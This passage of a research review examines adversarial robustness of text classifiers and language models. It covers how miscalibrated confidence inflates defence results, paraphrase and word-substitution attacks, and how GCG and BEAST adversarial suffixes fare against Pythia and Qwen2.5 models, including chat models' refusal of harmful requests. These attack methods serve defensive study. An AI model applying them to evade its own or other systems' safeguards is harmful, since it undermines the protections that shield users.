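| Ordinary, with enlarged logits | 37.7% → 31.4% | 54.4% → 17.8% | 59.3% → 20.5% | 65.6% → 21.6% |
| Ordinary, with normalised gradients | 33.7% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 18.8% | 53.0% → 21.4% | 59.1% → 21.1% |
| DDi | 39.2% → 31.8% | 56.5% → 18.4% | 61.1% → 23.1% | 66.7% → 22.9% |
| PGD, with normalised gradients | 39.9% → 33.7% | 58.0% → 17.7% | 64.5% → 25.2% | 67.0% → 25.7% |

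DDi lost between 93% and 99% of its gain, depending on the attack. PGD with normalised gradients lost all of its gain against TextFooler and almost 90% against PWWS and DeepWordBug. The remaining gain was about the same as PGD achieves without normalisation.

The results for ASCC look similar, but they are less reliable. Its recalibrated figures with normalised gradients are identical to its original figures without normalised gradients, including the variation between runs. Separately trained models are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

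Recalibration failed on the underconfident model, whose average confidence stayed at 50%. Raina and colleagues therefore searched directly for the temperature at which the DeepWordBug attack was most effective on validation texts. With that temperature, the model's accuracy under the attack fell from 32.2% to 22.0%, close to the ordinary model's 20.1%.

Miscalibrated confidence can also reverse the ranking of defences. Raina and colleagues trained five versions of DDi with different numbers of shifts and search steps. The version with the highest accuracy under PWWS, 61.1%, had the lowest after recalibration, 23.1%. The version that initially had the lowest accuracy, 31.7%, fell only to 29.9%.

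The gains from ordinary robustness training remained after recalibration, which changed the results very little for PGD, FreeLB and ASCC without normalised gradients. Recalibration also had little effect on the results of a model trained on DeepWordBug's altered texts, so that model's small transfer to other attacks was genuine. Its accuracy rose by 17 points under DeepWordBug, but by only 3 to 6 points under the three word-substitution attacks.

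Overconfidence also made RoBERTa and BERT look more robust on MR, and DeBERTa look more robust on tweets and AG News. On AG News, enlarging the logits raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 84.8% without changing any predictions. DDi reached 88.1% on AG News, but Raina and colleagues report recalibrated DDi results only for DeBERTa on MR.

### A higher temperature during training

Raina and colleagues also found that training at a high temperature made models more robust, even after recalibration. They divided the logits by a large number during training, so the model had to produce much larger margins to reach the same loss. At a training temperature of 200, it needs a margin of 800 to get the loss that a margin of 4 normally gives. Such a model is extremely overconfident at the normal temperature, so testing it fairly requires recalibrating it first.

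These are the results for DeBERTa on MR, again as accuracy under attack. The ordinary model also used normalised gradients, and its figures are recalibrated:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Temperature 200, not recalibrated | Temperature 200, recalibrated | Trained on DeepWordBug's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 32.4% | 38.9% | 35.8% | 34.7% |
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 56.6% | 26.8% | 22.4% |
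| PWWS | 21.4% | 61.0% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.1% | 67.2% | 35.2% | 37.4% |

The genuine robustness gains were 3 to 14 points, while clean accuracy fell by 1 point. Without recalibration, the 8-point gain against TextFooler would have looked like 38 points.

The high-temperature model had trained on no altered text, but it did almost as well against DeepWordBug as the model trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings, and somewhat better than that model against the other three attacks. Scores under TextFooler and DeepWordBug varied by more than 4 points between runs, so the exact order is uncertain. But a model can evidently gain protection against several attacks without learning anything specific to them, much as data augmentation helped against A2T on long reviews.

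The benefit depended on the data and the temperature. On MRPC, which asks whether two news sentences mean the same thing, a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 38.8% to 43.9%, but a temperature of 50 lowered it to 31.9%. On tweets, a temperature of 20 made almost no difference under TextFooler. On AG News, the same temperature lowered accuracy from 29.5% to 23.5% with the full training set, but raised it from 32.3% to 38.3% with 10,000 examples. Raina and colleagues do not explain this reversal.

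They suggest that larger margins make it harder for an attack to reach the point where the label changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the logits by 200 also enlarges every margin and changes no prediction. The margin has to grow faster than the effect of replacing a word. High temperatures may also help by letting easy examples influence training for longer. Normally the loss almost vanishes on examples the model already classifies confidently, so training mostly adjusts the model to the remaining ones. At a temperature of 200, the confidence stays near 50% for much longer.

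### The COLING 2025 benchmark

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (COLING 2025), Wang and Lin compared high-temperature training with other defences. Their benchmark covers sentiment (SST-2 and MR), paraphrase identification (MRPC), natural language inference (SciTail) and commonsense questions (SIQA and CSQA). They tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a larger model that turns texts into vectors. They attacked the models with TextFooler and TextBugger, but used only TextFooler on the commonsense questions.

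Three of the defences, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, shift the word vectors during training. Flooding-X stops the training loss from falling far below a chosen level. Label smoothing asks the model to give a little probability to the wrong labels too, and Wang and Lin tested a standard and an adversarial version. They call high-temperature training TTSO and use a temperature of 10. The table shows BERT's accuracy under attack on two of the datasets:

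| Defence | MR, TextFooler | MR, TextBugger | SciTail, TextFooler | SciTail, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 22.8% | 44.5% | 32.2% |
| PGD | 12.9% | 35.5% | 50.2% | 32.7% |
| FreeLB | 6.7% | 28.7% | 47.0% | 32.6% |
| TAVAT | 8.3% | 30.1% | 52.2% | 30.5% |
| Flooding-X | 5.4% | 27.0% | 49.6% | 35.3% |
| Label smoothing | 13.6% | 36.5% | 48.0% | 34.9% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 11.1% | 33.8% | 50.8% | 33.4% |
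| TTSO | 35.3% | 43.1% | 52.0% | 48.2% |
| TTSO++ | 38.1% | 45.3% | 54.5% | 49.9% |

The two attacks ranked the defences in the same order on MR but not on SciTail. There, TAVAT came second under TextFooler but last under TextBugger, where it did slightly worse than no defence. A benchmark with only TextFooler would have made TAVAT look like one of the best methods.

Part of TTSO's large lead on MR may come from miscalibrated confidence. Wang and Lin describe no recalibration before the attacks. In their results, a training temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler on MR by 31 points for BERT and 36 for RoBERTa. Raina and colleagues used the same temperature on the same dataset, recalibrated, and found gains of about 5 points for each model. The experiments were not identical, since Raina and colleagues' ordinary BERT scored 21.0% under TextFooler and Wang and Lin's only 3.9%. But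 the gains differ so much that TTSO should be retested with recalibration.

The number of queries also suggests that TTSO interferes with the search. On SST-2 under TextBugger, RoBERTa scored 52.5% with adversarial label smoothing, and the attack needed an average of 49 queries. With TTSO, it scored 56.8%, and the attack needed 102. Accuracy was similar but the number of queries doubled, so a better model seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. On the commonsense questions, where attacks used fewer than 20 queries on average, TTSO improved accuracy by only about 1 point.

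Wang and Lin attribute TTSO's success to softer, better calibrated predictions. Evidence from Raina and colleagues suggests the opposite, because training at a high temperature spreads the logits out and makes the model's confidence more extreme until someone rescales it.

TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's own variant. It sets the temperature separately for each example:

T = 10 + 0.5 · H(p),

where H(p) = −Σ p·log p is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty. The paper's description of the method is inconsistent. One passage gives uncertain examples a lower temperature, but the formula gives them a higher one.

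The formula also changes the temperature very little. With two labels, H(p) is at most about 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. TTSO++ beat TTSO by 2.8 points on MR under TextFooler, but when Raina and colleagues doubled the temperature from 10 to 20, DeBERTa's accuracy on the same test changed by only 0.1 points. Chance differences between training runs could therefore explain the advantage of TTSO++. Wang and Lin report one figure for each test, with no measure of variation.

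### Attacks that do not use confidence

Another way to detect the illusion is to include an attack that doesn't use the model's confidence. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) had already proposed testing models with both score-based and rule-based attacks. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence to find important words, while rule-based attacks use no information from the model, so miscalibration can't weaken them.

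They applied both to eight kinds of change, including typos, synonyms, changed word endings, new sentence structures and distracting additions. For each original text, they generated at least 100 altered versions at each of several degrees of change. They measured average accuracy over the versions, and worst-case accuracy, which counts a text as correct only if the model gets every version right.

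With the smallest amount of typos, RoBERTa's accuracy on SST-2 changed as follows, from 95.3% on the original texts:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| Score-based | 71.7% | 66.3% |

A typical rule-based typo did little harm, but for most reviews at least one of the many altered versions fooled the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the score-based attack did worse on this measure because it changes only the words that seem important and so tries fewer possibilities. An attack without access to the model's confidence can therefore be a demanding test if it gets enough attempts.

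They tested models without special robustness training and left comparing defences to later work. If their method were applied to DDi, a large gain against score-based attacks and none against rule-based ones would suggest that the defence only disrupts the search.

Disrupting the search may still have practical value. An attacker who sees only a confidence rounded to 1 cannot recover the logits and recalibrate them. Two recent defences for image classifiers disrupt the search on purpose. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) rescales the logits at random, which leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the confidence misleading for anyone who relies on it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) shapes the scores so that an attacker searches in the wrong direction and needs more queries. Such defences can make an attack harder, but they do not train a model to treat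 two wordings alike.

### False patterns in cross-attack tables

The model trained with DDi had learned almost nothing about any of these four attacks, yet before recalibration it gained 39 to 47 points against TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug, and only 8 against BAE. In a cross-attack table, this would look like protection against synonyms and misspellings that fails against words suggested by a language model, so the narrow-set explanation would seem to fit.

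BAE may have been weakened less because its replacements can reverse the meaning of a sentence. One such replacement can change the label immediately, so the attack depends less on small drops in confidence to guide it.

Without the BAE column, these results would look like general robustness, because DDi appeared to protect against both synonyms and misspellings although its training used neither. This apparent protection arose because all the attacks depended on the model's confidence, though large transfer between such different changes would normally be strong evidence of a wider invariance. Adding an attack that uses gradients would not necessarily reveal this, since the gradients of the confidence also shrink towards zero when a model is extremely overconfident.

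Raina and colleagues did not re-test A2T or FreeLB++. Ordinary robustness training kept its gains, so there is no particular reason to think the gains from these two methods are false. But on SNLI, the A2T-trained model misclassified more stored alterations than a new attack found, which is one sign that the attack's search was disrupted.

DDi showed the same sign. It classified 48.5% of texts correctly when Raina and colleagues reused texts that DeepWordBug had altered to fool an ordinary model, but 66.7% when they ran the attack afresh on DDi. The fresh attack should have done at least as much damage. Even the 48.5% overstated DDi's robustness, since its accuracy after recalibration was 22.9%.

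Recalibrating every model before filling in the table would remove this source of error with little extra work. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* suggests a further check, because its attacks include inserted content as well as edits found by search. Certified accuracy does not depend on a search, so it does not need these checks.

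## Training on paraphrases, back-translations and several attacks at once

Most of the cross-attack results so far concern attacks that change single words or letters. Yoo and Qi trained BERT on back-translations, but they ran only their own two word-substitution attacks against it. In *destroR*, Ahmed (2025) ran a broader test for Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh, training models on reworded sentences and then attacking them with both rewording and word substitution. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a later revision added most of the experiments described here.

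### Three ways of training Bangla classifiers

The revised study covers sentiment classification on four datasets, using five pretrained transformer models. BanglaBERT and BanglishBERT specialise in Bangla, MuRIL and IndicBERTv2 cover many Indian languages, and XLM-RoBERTa covers about a hundred languages.

Three of the five attacks are new. One rewords the sentence with a paraphrasing system, another uses back-translation, and the third hides a word and uses a language model to fill the gap, much as BAE does. The other two are TextFooler and BAE.

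Ahmed trained every model in three ways: on paraphrases, on back-translations, and on texts from all the attack families together. These are the attack success rates that remained against four of the attacks:

| Training texts | Paraphrase attack | Back-translation attack | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 16.4% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 56.2% |
| Back-translations | 15.4% | 20.9% | 32.0% | 54.8% |
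| All attack families | 14.1% | 20.7% | 30.9% | 51.7% |

Training on everything gave the lowest rate in every column. Training on paraphrases gave the highest, even against paraphrases.

Ahmed concludes that the protection is shared between attacks rather than specific to the one used in training. The first two rows allow a partial check. Back-translation training did better than paraphrase training against all four attacks, by 1.0 to 2.0 points. If each model had mainly learned to handle its own kind of rewording, paraphrase training should have done better against paraphrases. The advantage of back-translation training was largest against back-translations and smallest against paraphrases, as specific protection would predict, but those two advantages differ by only one point.

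The results show little sign of specific protection, but the rows would look just as similar if neither kind of training had protected the models at all. The comparison has no row for models without robustness training, so we can't tell how much any of the three regimes helped. If TextFooler had succeeded against 34% of texts before training, the best regime would have achieved almost nothing, but if it had succeeded against 80%, all three would have worked well.

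The study's abstract gives a single figure for BAE, a success rate of 54.2%, as evidence that word substitution is the stronger kind of attack. This figure probably describes the trained models rather than the missing baseline, because it is also the average of the three BAE figures in the table. If it described untrained models, training on paraphrases or back-translations would have made BAE slightly more successful.

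The first version of the study reported attacks on one BanglaBERT sentiment classifier that had no robustness training. Paraphrases fooled it in about 13% of attempts on each of two datasets, and back-translations in 18% and 14%. All of these rates are lower than the corresponding rates for the trained models in the revision, though the lowest of those, 14.1% for paraphrases, is close. The comparison shows that rates as low as 14% or 20% can occur without any defence. It is not evidence that training did harm, because the models and texts changed between versions.

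### What the combined regime includes

If the combined regime used texts from all five attacks, as its description suggests, its training included every attack in the table. Its results would then show that a model can learn from several attacks at once, but would not test transfer. If the regime used only the study's own three recipes, the lower rates under TextFooler and BAE would reflect transfer, but from fairly similar changes, because the word-swap recipe resembles BAE. Consistent with that resemblance, the combined regime differs most from back-translation training under BAE, by 3.1 points.

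A combined collection may also contain more altered texts than either of its parts, so some of the advantage could come from the extra training.

Chance is another possible cause of such small differences. In the first version, the paraphrase attack on one dataset covered 304 texts, so a success rate near 15% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Larger samples would reduce this error but not the variation between training runs, which Morris and colleagues found considerable. The revised study used one random seed throughout.

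No one checked whether the altered texts kept their meaning. In the first version, Ahmed acknowledges that one successful paraphrase had changed the meaning. In another example, back-translation turned a comment meaning roughly "extraordinary, in a word" into "it's unbelievable". The classifier changed its answer from positive to neutral, which counted as a successful attack, although the new comment is more ambiguous. Some back-translations were identical to the original, so they couldn't fool a model or teach it anything.

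These faults affect the attacks differently. BAE can replace a word with its opposite, so its 52% to 56% success rate may include cases where the model responded correctly to a changed meaning. BAE also searches for words that cause errors, while a paraphrasing system offers a limited number of rewrites. The paraphrase attack's lower success rate therefore doesn't show that models handle paraphrases better than synonyms.

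### Differences between the pretrained models

MuRIL was much more robust than the models built for Bangla, which Ahmed had not expected. Since all five models are transformers, the difference probably comes from their pretraining or from how they split words into pieces.

Miscalibrated confidence could contribute to MuRIL's lead under TextFooler and BAE. Recalibrating all five models would help determine whether it does. A lead under paraphrases and back-translations would be more convincing if those recipes rewrite the text without querying the model.

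### Training on controlled paraphrases

An earlier experiment with reworded sentences did include models without robustness training. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) introduced SCPN, a network designed to produce paraphrases that change a sentence's structure, which ordinary back-translation often leaves unchanged. AdvGLUE later used SCPN for some of its syntactic changes.

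The training data for SCPN came from more than 50 million pairs of English sentences, each consisting of an original and a back-translation from Czech. A parser identified the grammatical structure of each sentence. SCPN learned to produce one sentence of a pair from the other, given the structure the result should have.

To use SCPN, someone supplies a sentence and a template containing only the top two levels of the desired grammatical tree. A second network fills in the rest of the tree, and SCPN writes a sentence to fit. With a template that begins with a prepositional phrase, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier that had labeled the original correctly mislabeled the paraphrase, even though the words were nearly the same.

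For the main test, Iyyer and colleagues used ten templates drawn at random from the twenty most frequent. They compared the resulting paraphrases with the ten most probable back-translations of each sentence. The classifiers were LSTMs for two tasks, film-review sentiment (SST) and inference between short, simple sentences (SICK). An example counted as broken if the model got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong:

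| Paraphrases | Task | Broken before training | Broken after training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | SST | 41.8% | 31.4% | 83.1% → 83.0% |
| Back-translation | SST | 20.2% | 20.0% | 83.1% → 82.3% |
| SCPN | SICK | 33.8% | 19.8% | 82.1% → 82.7% |
| Back-translation | SICK | 20.4% | 11.2% | 82.1% → 82.0% |

Each row uses the same kind of paraphrase for training and testing. Training on SCPN's paraphrases removed a quarter of the failures on SST and two fifths of those on SICK, with almost no effect on clean accuracy. Training on back-translations worked about as well on SICK but had no real effect on SST.

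Wrong labels may explain the failure on SST better than the lack of syntactic variety in the back-translations, which Iyyer and colleagues blame. The test paraphrases had the same limited variety, so training on back-translations should still have helped. For each task, crowdworkers labelled 100 of the back-translations that had fooled the model, and their labels matched the originals for 81% on SICK and only 68% on SST. The full training set probably had fewer wrong labels, because paraphrases that fool a model are more likely than others to have changed the meaning.

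About 77% of SCPN's successful paraphrases kept the original label on each task. So roughly 10 of the 42 percentage points broken on SST may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a good model should respond to such changes.

The experiment does not measure transfer between kinds of paraphrase, because Iyyer and colleagues did not report how the model trained on SCPN paraphrases handled back-translations, or how the model trained on back-translations handled SCPN paraphrases. They also caution that their result shows robustness only to the templates they used. The model might have learned wording typical of those templates, an artifact of the attack, or it might have learned to tolerate changes in structure more generally. Training on ten of the twenty templates and testing on the other ten would help distinguish these possibilities.

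*destroR* comes closest to testing an unfamiliar style of paraphrase when it tests models trained on paraphrases against back-translations. Their rate of 22.9% is 2 points worse than that of models trained directly on back-translations. Without a baseline, this small difference could mean that protection transferred almost completely or that neither kind of training gave much protection.

### Combining edits to words and letters

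Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, trained models on several kinds of edit in the same text. Their method, A3T, starts from a list of permitted edits and a limit on how often each may occur:

S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)}

Here Tᵢ is a kind of edit and δᵢ is the maximum number of times it can be applied. For example, a list might allow up to two word deletions and two synonym substitutions. The edits cannot overlap, so a replaced word can't be replaced again.

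A3T combines search with interval bounds because search can miss the worst version of a text and the bounds can overestimate its loss. It searches for damaging deletions, insertions, duplications or swaps, then defines a region around each result that covers the permitted substitutions. Interval bounds give an upper limit on the loss in that region, and training lowers that limit.

To draw the region, A3T first lists every version xᵢ that differs from the text x by one substitution. If the total limit is δ, it moves each version further out, to

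vᵢ = x + δ·(xᵢ − x),

where x and xᵢ stand for the vectors of the texts. The region is the convex hull of x and all the points vᵢ. It contains every permitted combination of substitutions, but also impossible texts in which one word has moved δ times as far as its synonym. This makes the bounds looser as the limit grows.

Zhang and colleagues measured exhaustive accuracy, which counts a text as correct only if the model gets every permitted version right. They could check every version because they allowed only a few changes per text. Even a 56-word text with up to four deletions and two synonym substitutions had at most 68,002 versions. Like certified accuracy, this measure does not depend on an attack's search.

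A small convolutional network that reads whole words gave these exhaustive accuracies on SST-2:

| Permitted edits, up to two of each | Ordinary training | Random versions | HotFlip | A3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and synonyms | 64.4% | 66.0% | 68.3% | 71.2% |
| Duplications and synonyms | 47.9% | 49.7% | 56.0% | 62.7% |
| All three | 42.4% | 46.2% | 51.0% | 59.8% |

The A3T column shows the stronger version of A3T, which searches the deletions and duplications exhaustively during training. With all three kinds of edit, this version raised exhaustive accuracy by 17 points and lowered clean accuracy from 82.4% to 77.7%. A small network can evidently learn to resist several kinds of edit at once, though not completely.

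Changing only the training method made a good deal of difference to the accuracy of a network that reads characters. On SST-2, with one swap of neighbouring letters and one keyboard typo, exhaustive accuracy was 23.0% after ordinary training, 34.8% after HotFlip training and 48.7% after A3T. Training with bounds for both kinds of edit gave 47.0%, but accuracy on unedited text fell to 58.8%, compared with 70.2% for A3T.

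A search attack can also overstate robustness. In the same test, the HotFlip-trained network scored 63.9% against HotFlip, 29 points above its exhaustive accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues then raised the limits on word-level edits at test time. For a model trained on up to two deletions and two synonym substitutions, raising either limit from one to four reduced exhaustive accuracy by less than 2 points. For a model trained on duplications and synonym substitutions, raising the duplication limit from one to four reduced it by 11 points.

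Deletions probably did less damage because the attack could remove only five common words, such as "the" and "of". Many sentences contain few of them, so allowing more deletions adds few new versions. A duplication can repeat any word, including one that strongly affects the answer.

All of these tests apply more of an edit that was already used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on deletions and synonyms and had a test that also included duplications, but they did not report the model's results on that test, which would have shown whether protection extends to a new kind of edit. The range of edits within each kind was also narrow, since each word could be replaced only with its closest synonym.

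### Conflicts between kinds of change

When a model has learned to ignore only a few kinds of change, an obvious remedy is to train it on more, but work on images gives reason to expect a tradeoff. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) asked whether protecting a model against one kind of change can make it more vulnerable to another. They began with an artificial task in which this conflict is unavoidable.

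Suppose the correct label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features each average 0.02 times the label, with a standard deviation of 1. When the label is +1, the sum of the weak features averages about 200, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of their sum is therefore right about 98% of the time.

One attacker can change every feature by up to 0.04. This moves the average sum of the weak features from 200 to −200 but can't reverse the strong feature. Another attacker can make changes that total 2, enough to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but these barely affect the sum. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists only the first attacker, and one that relies on the sum resists only the second.

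Tramèr and Boneh proved that, on this problem, the average of any classifier's error rates against the two attackers is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They suggest that real models may rely on features with similar properties, but they don't claim that real data must work this way.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, found a milder conflict. One attack made small changes to every pixel, and the other limited the total change, so it could alter a few pixels heavily. A network trained only against the small changes scored 71.0% against them, but 16.4% when the attacker could choose either kind for each picture. A network trained only against the concentrated changes scored 66.2% against them.

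If training against the two kinds of change didn't conflict, one network could at best match both of the networks trained against a single kind, and score 66.2% against an attacker free to choose either. Training on the more damaging of the two versions of each picture gave 61.1%, and training on both versions gave 59.4%. Training on both versions used every picture with each kind of change, so its shortfall doesn't come from having fewer examples of either.

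The networks were large enough to fit the training data, since they classified all the altered training pictures correctly, but their robustness carried over less well to new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorized more because they failed to find features that resist both kinds of change.

### Whether text shows the same conflict

A similar conflict occurred in text when charCNN, trained on only one kind of change, scrambled words, got worse on typos. Training on both kinds almost removed the conflict, and charCNN scored less than 1 BLEU point lower on each kind than when it trained on that kind alone.

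In *destroR*, combined training protected slightly better against paraphrases and back-translations than training on either one alone. The differences are small, though, and unequal amounts of training text could hide a trade-off. *destroR* trained no models against only TextFooler or BAE, so it is unknown whether combining those attacks weakens protection.

A3T's results don't settle the question either. Exhaustive accuracy was lower with three kinds of edit than with two, but the larger set also gave the attacker more options. A direct test would attack the model trained on all three kinds using only the edits in each smaller set, then compare its accuracy with that of the model trained on that set.

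An attacker can also combine changes within one input. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed small pixel changes with slight rotations and shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. The networks had trained against both kinds of change, but only one at a time, and each change in the mixture was weaker than when used alone.

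A3T trains and tests on combinations of edits to words and letters. *destroR* applies its attacks separately, so its results don't show whether a model trained on all of them could handle a paraphrase that also contains substituted words.

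## Model size and large language models

Most of the models in these experiments had fewer than a billion parameters. If they were too small to learn invariance to many kinds of rewording, larger models with the same training should be better protected against kinds they weren't trained on. Comparisons between models that also differ in other ways don't test this well. DeBERTa beat the robustness-trained models on AdvGLUE, and MuRIL beat the Bangla specialists, but both were pretrained differently from the models they beat. CharCNN and meanChar differed in design rather than size.

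Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared models of different sizes with far fewer other differences between them. They tested ten Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, which share a basic design and learned from the same text. They also tested Qwen2.5, a newer family trained on far more text, at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model as a classifier on 20,000 examples of one task, such as recognising spam, classifying IMDB reviews or choosing the more harmless of two chatbot conversations.

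All three attacks add a short, mostly meaningless string without changing the original wording. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a damaging string, BEAST searches without gradients, and RandomToken tries random strings until one works. The added string rarely changes the right answer, so the labels are more reliable than after word substitution. But the experiments test whether a model can ignore added text, which is only indirect evidence of how it handles rewording.

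### Size without robustness training

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On IMDB, the GCG attack made the smallest Pythia model misclassify almost 100% of the reviews it had classified correctly, compared with less than 20% for the largest. But on spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and on harmlessness, but not on spam.

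The smallest and largest Pythia models both classified at least 98% of unaltered messages correctly, so differences in basic ability do not explain the spam result.

Howe and colleagues tested whether chat versions of Qwen2.5 would keep refusing harmful requests, and found that larger models were generally more robust. These models had already been through safety training, and the researchers suspect that larger models learn more from it, so the result doesn't separate the effect of size from that of training.

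### Adversarial training at different sizes

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to make 200 altered examples and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes, and accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

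Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness. They kept any advantage they had at the start, but the training did not widen it.

To measure transfer, Howe and colleagues changed the strength of the attack, its method or the position of the added text:

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 search steps | GCG, 128 search steps | Models of all sizes improved at similar rates |
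| GCG | BEAST | All sizes gained, and size neither helped nor hurt |
| RandomToken | GCG | Small models gained more than large ones |
| GCG, text at the end | GCG, text 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their protection, while small ones gained slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG, text at the end | GCG, text at the start | No model was reliably protected |

The transfer from GCG to BEAST resembles the protection that Dong and colleagues found when they changed the search but kept the same synonyms. Both attacks add meaningless text to the end of the input, so a model that has learned to ignore such text should resist either one. Overconfidence probably doesn't explain the gains. GCG tries to lower the loss for the wrong label, and for a very confident model that loss almost equals the margin between the two logits. The loss therefore still responds to small changes even when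 the confidence rounds to 1.

Training on random strings lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models could learn even from a crude attack because they had not yet learned simple ways of spotting an odd ending.

The best evidence that size matters is that small models adapted badly when the added text moved to a new position. A shortage of examples can't explain this, because the smallest Pythia model went through 60 rounds of training and built up a pool of 12,000 altered examples, while the largest went through 5 rounds and built up 1,000. However, long training with the text always at the end may have taught the small models to rely on that position. The size a model needed also depended on the task. Models with about half a billion parameters coped with the new position on spam,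 but a Qwen2.5 model of that size did not on the harder harmlessness task.

The failure with text at the start resembles that of the reading models that learned to ignore a distractor only at the end of a paragraph. Wang and Bansal fixed that problem by varying the distractor's position in training, and their network was far smaller than the largest Pythia model. This suggests that narrow training data, rather than lack of capacity, left the large models unprotected.

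However, the two kinds of network process text differently. Pythia processes it from left to right, so text added at the start can change how it represents every later word, but text added at the end cannot change how it represents anything earlier. This may make attacks at the start harder to defend against, whatever the model's size. Training Pythia with added text in random positions would show how much of the difficulty remains. Howe and colleagues also ran the attack that adds text at the start only once per model, because it required a lot of computation.

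### The cost of attack and defence

A success rate at one attack strength can be misleading, because a determined attacker can keep searching. Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly with the amount of computation spent on the attack, roughly according to

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀(κ) + b,

where p is the success rate, κ is the computation, and a and b are constants for a given model and task. When p is small, doubling the computation multiplies the success rate by about 2ᵃ. Larger models usually had a smaller a, but on spam under BEAST the pattern was reversed for Pythia.

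Next they asked how much computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. For every model size, doubling the training computation less than doubled the computation the attacker needed. If it raised the attacker's computation by only 41%, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much training computation to make the attacker use twice as much. The defender was at an even greater disadvantage when the test attack differed from the one used in training.

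Larger models were harder to attack for a given amount of defence computation. Howe and colleagues infer that if this trend continued, attacking very large models could eventually take more computation than defending them. This is an extrapolation, since the attacker had the advantage at every size they studied. They also compare the computation used for training, which the defender does once, with the computation needed to attack a single input.

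### Large language models on AdvGLUE

Researchers also use AdvGLUE to test large language models, which can often do a task from written instructions without further training. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two later benchmarks of the same kind. AdvGLUE++ adds altered texts aimed at newer language models, and PromptBench alters the instructions given to a model rather than the text it has to classify. *aiXamine* (2025), a system for testing the safety of language models, includes 576 AdvGLUE prompts.

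A high score on such a test shows that a model handles those particular texts. If the model had no robustness training, the score doesn't show whether training against one kind of change protects against another.

The score may also reflect memorisation, because AdvGLUE dates from 2021 and its texts may have entered the training data of later models. Even a model that has never seen the altered texts could benefit from having seen the originals, which come from public GLUE data and have the same labels. Such a model could recognise a film review despite a changed word and recall the right answer. Applying the same attacks to unpublished reviews would show how much memorisation affects the score.

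*Decomposed Trust* (2025) tests compressed language models on AdvGLUE++ and measures robustness by the drop in accuracy from original to altered texts. Like attack success rate, this measure can make weak models look more robust, because they have fewer right answers to lose. This matters particularly for compressed models, since compression may also lower accuracy on the original texts.

*Generalizing Trust* (2025) comes closer to testing transfer between attacks, because it fine-tunes models on 40% of AdvGLUE++ and tests them on another 20%. But it pools the results over all five attacks, so a model can do well by learning patterns that the training and test texts share. Training on four of the attacks and testing on the fifth would test transfer with the same data.

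### Newer models and reworded questions

New rewordings at least avoid the risk that a model has memorised the altered text. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small language model to reword factual questions so that another model would get them wrong. A rewording earned a reward only if the language model DeepSeek-V3 judged that it kept the question's meaning and that the answer had become wrong. It earned more if it differed from other rewordings of the same question.

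They then tested eight models on questions that each model had originally answered correctly. The table shows, for five of them, how often at least one of five rewordings kept the meaning but produced a wrong answer:

| Model | SimpleQuestions | PopQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 86.7% | 82.2% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73.7% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 71.2% | 81.9% | 86.9% |
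| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.4% | 60.8% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 26.0% | 17.6% | 14.6% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, a tenfold increase in size made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. GPT-5 did much better, but it differs from the others in both training and size, so the comparison can't show which helped. The rewording model had also learned from the errors of the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which may have put that family at a disadvantage.

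Some failures on reworded questions may have little to do with the wording. The smallest Qwen2.5 model answered only 21% of the original SimpleQuestions set correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses that it would not repeat. Asking the original questions again with trivial changes would give a baseline for how often this happens.

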